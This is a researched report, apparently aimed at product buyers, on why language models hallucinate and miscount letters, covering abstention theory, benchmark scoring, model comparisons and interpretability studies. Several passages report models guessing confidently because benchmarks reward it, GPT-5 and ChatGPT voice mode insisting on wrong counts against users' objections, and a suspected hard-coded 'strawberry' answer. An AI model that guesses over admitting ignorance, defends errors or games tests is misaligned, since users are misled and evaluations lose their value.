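This is consistent with the argument about facts that appear once, since both depend on how much of what users ask is missing from the training data. The Rote Memorizer succeeds because its data eventually include almost everything users ask about, but a real developer's text always lacks a great deal, including every private handbook.

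### When the future differs from the training data

Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if users ask different questions or the right answers change. Bowen Xu (2025) builds an argument on this point in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. In an open world, a system faces tasks that nobody specified in advance, and the future may not resemble the past. For example, Bertrand Russell's turkey expects breakfast every morning because the farmer has always brought it, and it is wrong on the day it is slaughtered.

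Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and further training can in principle correct it. In false generalisation, a model extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold. Xu calls this type inevitable because no finite amount of experience can rule it out. Xu doesn't count outdated answers as hallucinations, but they can still mislead users, such as an employee who relies on last year's leave figure.

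According to the same argument, two obvious remedies would not solve the problem. A second model that checks the first one's answers also has to generalise, so it will sometimes be wrong about new cases. Abstaining whenever a question is new would make the system useless. If a model has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, users will expect it to work out 1 × 2 even if it has never seen that sum.

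This is a philosophical argument about induction, and it applies equally to human experts. It shows that nobody can promise perfect answers to every future question, but it gives no error rate. It also matters less for narrower products. For a chatbot that answers questions about one handbook, the relevant changes are mostly revisions to the handbook, and the employer knows when those happen.

### What abstention costs

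A program that is allowed to abstain can avoid every error by never answering. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks how large a set of yes-or-no questions such a program can be certain to answer correctly.

The example comes from arithmetic. From a standard set of axioms, mathematicians can prove some statements, disprove others, and do neither for the rest. Logicians have long known that no program can always finish and also answer yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved.

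Waiting longer does not solve the problem. A program could search for a proof and a disproof at the same time and report whichever it found first. It would eventually answer for every statement that has a proof or a disproof, but it would run forever on the rest. While it was running, a user could not tell whether an answer would ever come.

Imamura claims no new mathematics and says that the result describes a worst case. Imamura does not estimate how often a real model hallucinates or how often it would need to decline to answer. Imamura also notes that the result does not apply to subjects where a program can settle every question, such as arithmetic that uses only addition. Looking up a leave entitlement in a handbook is much closer to those subjects than to subjects where no program can.

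### Systems that must answer and systems that may decline

Suppose employees ask the benefits chatbot 40 questions about payments that appear nowhere in its documents or training text. If each payment could be any of eight equally likely figures and the chatbot must name one, it will get about 35 of the 40 wrong. Such errors will continue as long as the information is missing and the chatbot has to answer.

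Kalai and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case, in which every question has one correct answer and "I don't know" is not allowed. This version has no δ term, so the limit applies even to poorly calibrated models. It also covers models that are too weak for the task. For example, an old type of model that looks only at the last two words cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence can distinguish them, so the limit in this example comes from the model's design.

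If the chatbot may decline to answer, none of these theorems sets a minimum error rate above zero. But declining can also lose correct answers. A chatbot that could perfectly identify the 40 hopeless questions would lose only about five lucky guesses a month. One that had to decline 100 questions to catch the same 40 would send 60 employees to the benefits office for answers it could have given them.

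The size of that loss depends on how well the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be right, and bigger models are not always better at this. In an example from OpenAI's post, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with a little ability has to estimate which questions it can handle.

Letting a model decline to answer doesn't prevent every error. If the handbook itself is wrong, or the training text repeats a popular myth, the model may give a false answer because its sources make that answer look likely. The buyer has to fix that by correcting the documents.

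When a vendor says that mathematics makes some hallucination inevitable, the buyer can ask for examples of hallucinations from the product's own logs. For each one, the vendor should be able to explain what information was missing and why the product could not have declined to answer. If the product invented a figure for employee leave because a search failed, the error was avoidable, since the product could have declined to answer.

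## How much do training and product choices change the hallucination rate?

No theorem shows that a product must state falsehoods if it is allowed to decline to answer, but current models differ greatly in how often they decline. On one test of factual knowledge in autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to about 4% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with about 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both are large commercial language models, so what they have in common cannot explain the gap.

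### Why guessing wins on most tests

Most benchmarks rank models by accuracy, the percentage of questions they get right. An unanswered question earns no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will tend to rank above an equally knowledgeable one that leaves questions unanswered when unsure.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. An accuracy ranking puts o4-mini two points ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

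The researchers accept that a test does not directly cause hallucinations. Tests contribute indirectly, because developers want good scores and train their models accordingly. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the problem comes from this pressure, because developers seldom publish exactly what they reward in training.

### A threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising confident errors more than uncertainty. Their paper, a version of which *Nature* published in April 2026, gives a scoring rule for this. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t* and tells the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

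That penalty makes honesty the best strategy. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*), which is positive, gives *p* − *t*. Answering therefore gains points when *p* is above *t* and loses them when *p* is below it.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains an average of 0.6 points by answering (0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6). A model that is 60% likely to be right loses an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score.

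Under this penalty, o4-mini would score 24 − 225 = −201 per 100 SimpleQA questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 78 = −56. Both would score lower than a program that always answered "I don't know". However, nobody had told either model about such a penalty, and they might have declined more questions if they had been told.

A buyer can use the same arithmetic to work out how confident the product should be before it answers. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the product should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% when the harm and the benefit are equal, 83% when the harm is five times as large and 90% when it is nine times as large. Putting a threshold in the system prompt is easy to try, but it helps only if the model can distinguish answers that are 60% likely to be right from those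 that are 90% likely.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They do not think a few extra tests with better scoring will make much difference while hundreds of others reward guessing.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to the paper, an AI system wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. Models must answer from memory, without tools.

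A separate model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.
- The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

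The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Buyers need a stricter rule if errors are expensive for them.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. It leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of the model's answers are false. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still makes 10 errors, but the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%.

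Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected faulty or ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

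The new version also has public and private questions. When it launched, 86 models scored almost the same on both, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If models later do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the likely reason.

Even scores from the same version of a benchmark can shift for reasons unrelated to the models being tested. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers on several of its tests, and scores rose slightly. A vendor that compares its new product's score with a rival's score from six months earlier may be comparing results from two different tests.

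### Two models with the same net score

On the revised questions, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, and Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Out of every 100 questions, Argon gets about 48 right and wrongly answers about 4% of the other 52, or about two. Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and wrongly answers 22 of the other 32.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
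|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 68 |
| Wrong | 2 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 50 | 10 |
| Net score | 46 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs five points | 38 | −42 |

The two models tie on net score, but Fable 5.1 makes about eleven times as many errors as Argon. If a wrong answer loses five times as many points as a right one gains, Argon scores 38 and Fable 5.1 scores −42, which is worse than the zero a product would score by declining every question. If a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right one gains, for instance because an expert checks every answer anyway, Fable 5.1 scores higher.

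The comparison shows how the models behave by default under the test's instructions. A product builder who told Fable 5.1 about the five-point penalty might get fewer wrong answers from it. Reasoning effort seems to matter little for this kind of question, since more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Fable 5.1 was 68% accurate at its "max" setting and 67% accurate at the level below. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

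A model can keep its error rate low without giving up as many right answers as Argon does. Argon's sibling, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right answers and four or five wrong ones. If each wrong answer lost five points, Carbon would score about 36, nearly level with Argon, while answering many more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis weights these results another way in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. By that formula, Argon earns about 9.6 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4. The same answers can produce a tie, a narrow lead or a large one, so a buyer should ask which formula a vendor's ranking uses.

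### How the rate moves between releases

Comparing two companies' models leaves many possible explanations, including their size and training data. Successive models from one company make a somewhat cleaner comparison.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the original AA-Omniscience questions in late 2025, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The newer model had learned more facts but was just as likely to guess when it lacked one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports. Accuracy slipped from 56% to 55%, while wrong answers fell from about 39 per 100 questions to about 22.

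These figures don't show exactly what Google changed, but it was most likely how readily the model answers when it is unsure, which is shaped by post-training. If the new model had simply known more, its accuracy would have risen.

Upgrading to a newer model can also raise the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on the old questions in September and found that accuracy had risen from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. In each 100 questions, the newer model gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so its net score did not change.

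A model's size affects its knowledge more than its tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the original test, reported that larger models tended to be more accurate. But Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models, less than a third of GPT-5's.

This evidence suggests that the differences in hallucination rates come mainly from the training objective, rewards and settings rather than the architecture. It does not prove that any developer could match Argon's rate without losing accuracy, because the models also differ in ways their makers keep private.

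### What a cautious model withholds

Argon's low error rate comes with about 50 unanswered or partly answered questions in every 100. A model can have an even lower rate and still be useless. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A hallucination rate quoted by a vendor is therefore incomplete without the model's accuracy.

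The table deducts nothing when a model declines a question, but someone usually has to deal with that question. Suppose we deduct half as much for each declined question as a right answer earns, because an employee then phones the benefits office. If a wrong answer loses one point, this lowers Argon's score from 46 to 21 and Fable 5.1's from 46 to 41. The two models score the same if a wrong answer loses two points. If it loses five, Argon scores 13 and Fable 5.1 scores −47.

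The right balance differs between tasks. Artificial Analysis points out that a model's attempt at writing code for a new feature can be useful even if it might fail, but that a model should never make up facts. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while an employee who reads "five days" has no similar way to check the answer.

### Errors on rare topics

Training a model to abstain does not teach it any facts. When the training text mentions something once or never, post-training can at best turn a false answer into "I don't know". Even Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the revised test, answers only about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

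An average can hide these errors. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 1,000 questions a month, and gets 1% of the 950 routine ones wrong and 40% of the 50 about rarely used rules. That is about 30 errors, or 3% overall. A vendor could truthfully quote the 3%, but an employee asking about a rarely used rule, such as adoption leave, would still have a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

A model that does well in one subject may not do well in another either. When the original test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Artificial Analysis advised choosing a model by its intended use instead of by the overall ranking. Performance can also vary within a subject. A model that does well on tax in general may do poorly on questions about the tax treatment of adoption benefits.

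### What retrieval and web search change

Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks, so it addresses a cause of hallucination that better scoring cannot. It also changes which abilities matter. Google DeepMind (2025) gives separate scores in its FACTS benchmarks for answering from memory, answering with a search tool, sticking to a supplied document and answering questions about images. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on the memory test and 55% on the search test.

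Those gains came in the same upgrade that left the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate at 88%. The tests differ, but their results are consistent. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts and searched better than its predecessor, but it was no more likely to decline to answer when neither memory nor search supplied the answer.

That willingness still matters in a product with retrieval, because searches fail. Suppose the benefits chatbot's search finds the right passage for 90 questions in 100, and the model misreports two of those passages. A model that guesses on seven of the other 10 questions and gets all seven wrong makes nine errors in total. A model that declines all 10 makes two. Improving the search and teaching the model to abstain would both reduce the first model's errors, while a better search would mainly reduce the second model's referrals.

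Hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience do not apply directly when a product's search fails to find the answer. A failed search often returns a related page, which may make a wrong figure look well supported. A product builder has to measure the rate in these cases with the product's own documents.

Even with web search, a model still needs stored knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find irrelevant pages.

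Retrieval reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, as lawyers have found with search-based legal research tools. How much it helps a particular product depends mostly on how often the product's search finds the right passage.

### Summarising a supplied document

A buyer who wants contract summaries needs a different test from AA-Omniscience, whose questions require facts that are absent from the input. A model can do well on those questions by declining to answer, but declining is rarely useful when someone wants a lease summarised. In a summary task, the facts are all in the document, and the model fails by contradicting it or adding something to it.

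Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, includes a check of this kind. The model reads the case documents for each of 120 tasks and writes memos, deposition summaries and similar papers. One AI judge then lists statements that may be false, with quotations as evidence. A second judge looks in the documents for reasons to dismiss each flagged statement. The remaining statements fall into three groups: those that contradict a document, those that attribute content to a document that doesn't contain it, and claims about the case with no basis in the files.

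A single serious error of this kind reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Artificial Analysis adopted the rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one thorough answer to another. The check doesn't cover whether the answer states the law correctly. A memo could cite a court case that does not exist and still pass, so a law firm would need a further test for citations.

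Models can rank differently on different tests because the tasks differ. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest combined score of 15 models on Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, but one of the higher hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The FACTS score combines tasks that use supplied documents, memory, search and images, so it doesn't measure summarizing alone, and Google DeepMind also makes Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, a buyer could have drawn opposite conclusions about the model's factual reliability from the two results.

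Longer answers have more chances to go wrong, so a vendor's error rate per claim can sound far better than its rate per document. If errors were independent, a model that misstates one claim in 200 would make at least one error in about 63% of 200-claim memos.

### Does the model have the information it needs to abstain?

Training can teach a model to decline the right questions only if something inside the model distinguishes them from the rest. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten openly available models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights each. They used three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable questions in the first set had no definitive answer, those in the second came with passages that lacked the answer, and those in the third required several steps of reasoning and a document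 that had been removed.

The researchers looked at the model's scores for the first token of its reply. They compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin something like "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, this comparison predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

The scores also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In random pairs with one of each, the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But they still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

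To find where this preference arises, the researchers attached a dial to each small component in a model's layers. They adjusted all the dials together so that the model would answer or abstain when it should. They then applied pressure to turn every dial up, and separately down, and noted which ones resisted. Typically, about 5% did. The components that pushed the model towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

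Simply strengthening the late components made the models more likely to decline questions, but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Moderate strengthening cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%.

A small add-on program did better. It used the signals from those components to determine whether the model should answer, without changing the model's weights. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with about 69% for the models alone, and it also helped on two sets of questions that were absent from its training. Most of the benefit came from restoring useful answers, as wrongly declined questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The reported accuracy implies that the models would still answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

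These results make it less likely that such errors come purely from a model's architecture, because an unchanged model already contained information that it failed to use. They also suggest that post-training could help, although Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain the models to test this. The study covers only questions that have no answer in the material or in the world. Its results may not apply to AA-Omniscience questions, which do have answers, because a model that has stored a wrong answer may show no sign of doubt. A product builder who wanted to try the add-on would need access to the model's internal signals, either by using a model with published weights or by persuading the developer to build in the add-on.

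## Why do models miscount, and what fixes it?

A chatbot that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" reads the word as tokens, chunks of text that hide the individual letters but don't destroy the information about them. Tokens don't fully explain miscounting, because some models also miscount lists in which every item is a single token. In several small models, researchers have found the right count in the middle layers and a wrong one in the answer. A model can avoid many of these errors by working through the letters in writing or running a one-line program, so a buyer needs to know whether the product does this when an employee asks it to count something.

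### What the model receives

A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which reach the model as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Nothing about the number 15717 shows that "berry" has two r's.

But a token always stands for the same letters, so the letter count can be worked out from the tokens. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that the number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of the times it appears in each token. Every r in "strawberry" falls inside exactly one of its three tokens, so the total is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model has a finite set of tokens, so it could in principle store how many of each letter every token contains and add up the numbers. Boman reports no experiments, so the proof shows only that a model could count this way.

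A model has to learn which letters each token contains from its training text, and ordinary text seldom spells words out. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out that a model that doesn't fully know the letters in one token will get the total wrong even if it counts perfectly. For example, a model that had learned that "berry" contains one r would answer "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry".

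### Which words cause errors

If tokens were the main cause of miscounting, errors would depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this with questions built from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. It used seven older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each had to reply with only a number, so none could spell the word out first.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
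|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | The s's in "mississippi" (4) | 77% | 89% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48% | 66% |
| Locate a letter's first occurrence | The first e in "cheese" (position 2, counting from 0) | 44% | 65% |
| Locate a letter's last occurrence | The last n in "cinnamon" (position 7, counting from 0) | 32% | 63% |

The number of tokens in a word had almost nothing to do with whether a model counted a letter correctly. The average correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Models did worse on longer words (an average correlation of −0.21) and on letters that appeared several times (−0.31). None of these relationships is strong, and a correlation does not prove a cause.

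Tokens mattered more when the model had to locate a letter. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter best predicted errors. This fits Boman's sum, because a model can count the r's in "berry" without knowing their order but needs to know how the token is spelled to locate the last one.

The models also tended to count too low. Most letters in a short word appear only once, so a model that tends to answer "1" will often be right by luck but fail on words with repeated letters. Larger models were not always more accurate. Mistral 7B got 72% of the letter counts right, compared with 62% for Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many weights.

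### A right count that does not reach the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside 12 openly available models with 2 billion to 9 billion weights, half of them base models and half post-trained. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as its answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Base models from the Gemma and Qwen families nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers across the three numbers.

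The researchers then trained probes, simple programs that estimate one fact from the numbers passing through a layer. In most layers, the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time for words they had not been trained on, even when the model then answered wrongly. The last layers instead pushed the output towards the answer the model usually gives. In the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30%.

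A probe shows that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it. Probes in the same Qwen model were also less accurate at the point where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had faded before the last layers could suppress it.

Datta and colleagues call the failure structural because larger models and post-trained versions showed it too. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they did not try training a model to count, and they note that their results may not apply to much larger models.

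Some models miscount words even when each word is exactly one token, so the tokenizer cannot explain these errors. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five models the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Each "apple" was one token. Llama 3.2 answered 8 in its 1-billion-weight version and 14 in its 3-billion-weight version, and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. Each of these three models repeated its wrong answer on every run. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, correctly answered 10.

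In the three models that failed, the wrong number came from a block of calculations about 85% to 93% of the way through the model's layers. In the smaller Llama model, this block produced "8" for every list Venkatesh checked from 8 to 15 apples, so it was responding to the list's format, not its length. Disabling the block did not fix the model, which still answered 8 for 10 apples and now answered 16 for 12.

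Probes could read the number of items in the list almost perfectly in these models. But each extra apple also makes the input one token longer, so the probes may have been reading the length of the input instead of a count.

Small changes in format provide better evidence that the larger Llama model can count to ten. It answered correctly when commas or line breaks separated the words, and when Venkatesh reworded the request as a "how many" question. The model was the same each time, so its architecture cannot have prevented the right answer.

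### What one pass can compute

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with circuits to survey what a fixed stack of layers can compute. Circuits in the class TC0 have a fixed number of layers, but each layer can get wider as the input gets longer. Each component either reverses a yes or no, or checks whether all, any, or more than half of its inputs are yes. Under a common assumption about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems that TC0 circuits can solve.

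Those circuits can count. Suppose a majority component receives a yes for each r in "strawberry" and a no for each of the other seven letters. If we add five fixed yeses, the component has 15 inputs and needs eight yeses for a majority, so it outputs yes only if the word has at least three r's. A second component with three fixed yeses has 13 inputs and needs seven, so it outputs yes only if there are at least four r's. For "strawberry" the first component outputs yes and the second outputs no, so the count is three. A longer word needs more components but not more layers, because the components all work at the same time.

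Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a transformer cannot count in a single pass. They argue that counting takes one step per item, so a long enough list will need more steps than any fixed number of layers can perform. That is true of counting items one after another, as a person does, but a network can also count them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues accept that a transformer with weights set by hand could do something like this, but their stronger point is that ordinary training does not seem to produce such weights.

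Other work supports the distinction between what a transformer could compute and what it learns. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that transformers can check quite complicated conditions on counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. But they also cite many experiments in which transformers easily learned to check whether a text has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even. One proposed reason is that adding or removing a single a always changes whether the number is even but rarely changes which letter is in the majority.

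### Why long and varied lists are harder

A TC0 circuit can get wider for a longer input, but a finished model keeps the same weights whatever the input's length. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) works out what this means for counting how often one token appears in a list.

The network represents each token as a row of numbers. If the row has at least as many places as the vocabulary has tokens, each token in the vocabulary can have its own place, where the network can keep a separate count. Commercial models have far more tokens than places, so tokens have to share places and their counts interfere with each other.

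The network could instead use attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, to pick out only the matching ones. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it selects. With four matches, each gets 1/4, and a later part of the network has to convert 1/4 back into 4. 1/3 and 1/4 are easy to tell apart, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, for this method, the part that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the longest list the network has to count.

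They also trained small transformers from scratch to count. As the number of different tokens outgrew the number of places, the models made more errors, until they did no better than guessing. Adding layers delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Models trained on lists of 50 items also failed on longer lists.

Training text made a large difference to finished models. The researchers asked four models with 2 billion to 4 billion weights to give a count immediately. Qwen 2.5, whose training included a lot of code and mathematics, and Phi 3.5 Mini, which was trained mostly on synthetic text, made much smaller errors than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. All four still got worse as the lists grew, which Yehudai and colleagues attribute to the architecture. Their proofs make this plausible for long lists, but tests on four small models can't establish the length at which a much larger one would begin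 to fail.

### What written-out reasoning adds

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can write a running total after each item. In each pass, it then only has to find the next item and add one if it matches, rather than count the whole list in a single pass.

The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare three cases:

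- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about ten steps for 1,000 tokens, the transformer can do little more than it could in one pass.
- With a number of steps proportional to the input's length, it can imitate any machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. Checking whether the number of a's is even needs only two states, and each a switches between them.
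- If the steps can grow as a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve within some such number of steps.

One problem that becomes solvable is working out whether you can get from one point to another on a map of one-way streets. A transformer cannot solve this in a single pass for maps of every size, unless a widely held but unproved belief about circuits is false.

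These results assume ideal weights and, in places, a slightly modified transformer, so they show what reasoning makes possible, not what a particular product will do. When Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to reason step by step, it still failed on longer lists. It lost its place, inserted items that were not in the list, and sometimes wrote out the result of a program it had never run.

### How the fixes compare

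Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked for the number of a's. They tested two fixes, separately and together. One was to have the model reason first instead of answering at once. The other was to put each letter in quotation marks and separate the letters with commas, so that each letter became its own token.

| Letters in the string | Plain string, immediate answer | Plain string, reasoning | Separated letters, immediate answer | Separated letters, reasoning |
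|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30% | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| 20–30 | 15% | 9% | 16% | 82% |
| 30–40 | 6% | 2% | 8% | 56% |

Neither fix helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy from 30% to 97% on the shortest strings. On longer plain strings, reasoning made the answers worse, perhaps because the model made mistakes copying out the letters.

This may explain why Uzan and Pinter found that tokens had so little effect. Their models had to answer at once, and separating the letters does not help much in that case. A model that counts letter by letter has to identify each letter in turn, and tokens hide the letters. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for combining the two fixes still applies.

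A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly, with all four e's, but insisted there were three. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a stronger one but had not done so here, so part of the fault lay in a product setting.

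A system-prompt instruction can make a model count step by step without the user having to ask. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) quotes a line from Anthropic's instructions to its chatbot at the time, which told Claude to count words, letters or characters explicitly, "by assigning a number to each", before it answered. By October 2025, the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* had no such line. Later training may have made the line unnecessary, but its removal doesn't prove that.

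The line would not have helped companies that rent Anthropic's models, because Anthropic applies these prompts only to its own website and mobile apps. A product builder who saw Claude count correctly on Anthropic's website would have had to write a similar instruction for their own product.

Training a model on known failures can be misleading, because the model may learn the answer to one question instead of a method for counting. *Blueberry Hill* (Healy, August 2025) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry" and defended its answer against objections. Readers suggested rewording the question, but this did not impress Healy. An employee who wants a quick count is unlikely to try several wordings.

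In April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one was told it had only one, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026). When the reporter tried both words on GPT-5.5, it was right about "strawberry" but found only two r's in "cranberry". TechRadar speculates that OpenAI may have hard-coded the "strawberry" answer. These few tests can't establish an error rate, but they show that a correct answer about "strawberry" is poor evidence of a general fix.

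Broader training looks more promising. The better results from Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini suggest that training on code and logic exercises helps with counting, although those models differ from the others in many other ways.

Running code is the most dependable fix for miscounting in text. In the programming language Python, the instruction "strawberry".count("r") returns 3 every time. Yehudai and colleagues recommend handing counting to code, though they did not measure how well models do this. It works only if the model runs the code and the code counts the right thing. For example, the same instruction finds only two r's in "Raspberry" because it treats the capital R as a different character.

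The program also needs the right input. If the benefits chatbot copies only 22 of an employee's 23 leave dates into the program, it will count those 22 correctly, but the employee's total will be wrong. A product builder can avoid this by having the software pass the employee's original text directly to the program.

### Letters, lists and images

The 2026 reports of mistakes with letters describe individual attempts with GPT-5.5 and GPT-Live-1. They show that widely used products still made such mistakes that year, but not how often. They also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

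Counting the entries in a list is a different problem, because the model doesn't need to know how each entry is spelled. The list's length and variety matter more. The two Qwen models that correctly counted ten apples failed when Venkatesh replaced the fifth apple with a banana and asked for the number of apples. One answered 10 and the other 8. Real lists are usually mixed, so a demonstration with identical items can make a product look more reliable than it is. The models Venkatesh tested have at most 7 billion weights and had to answer immediately, so a large model that reasons first or runs code could do much better.

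Counting objects in an image is a separate task that none of these studies tested. To count pallets in a warehouse photograph, the software first has to identify them, and one pallet may hide another. Spelling words out doesn't help with this, and code can only add up the pallets the software has already found. A vendor's results on letters or lists are therefore very weak evidence of how accurately its software will count stock in photographs.

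## Does sycophancy come from the architecture or from training?

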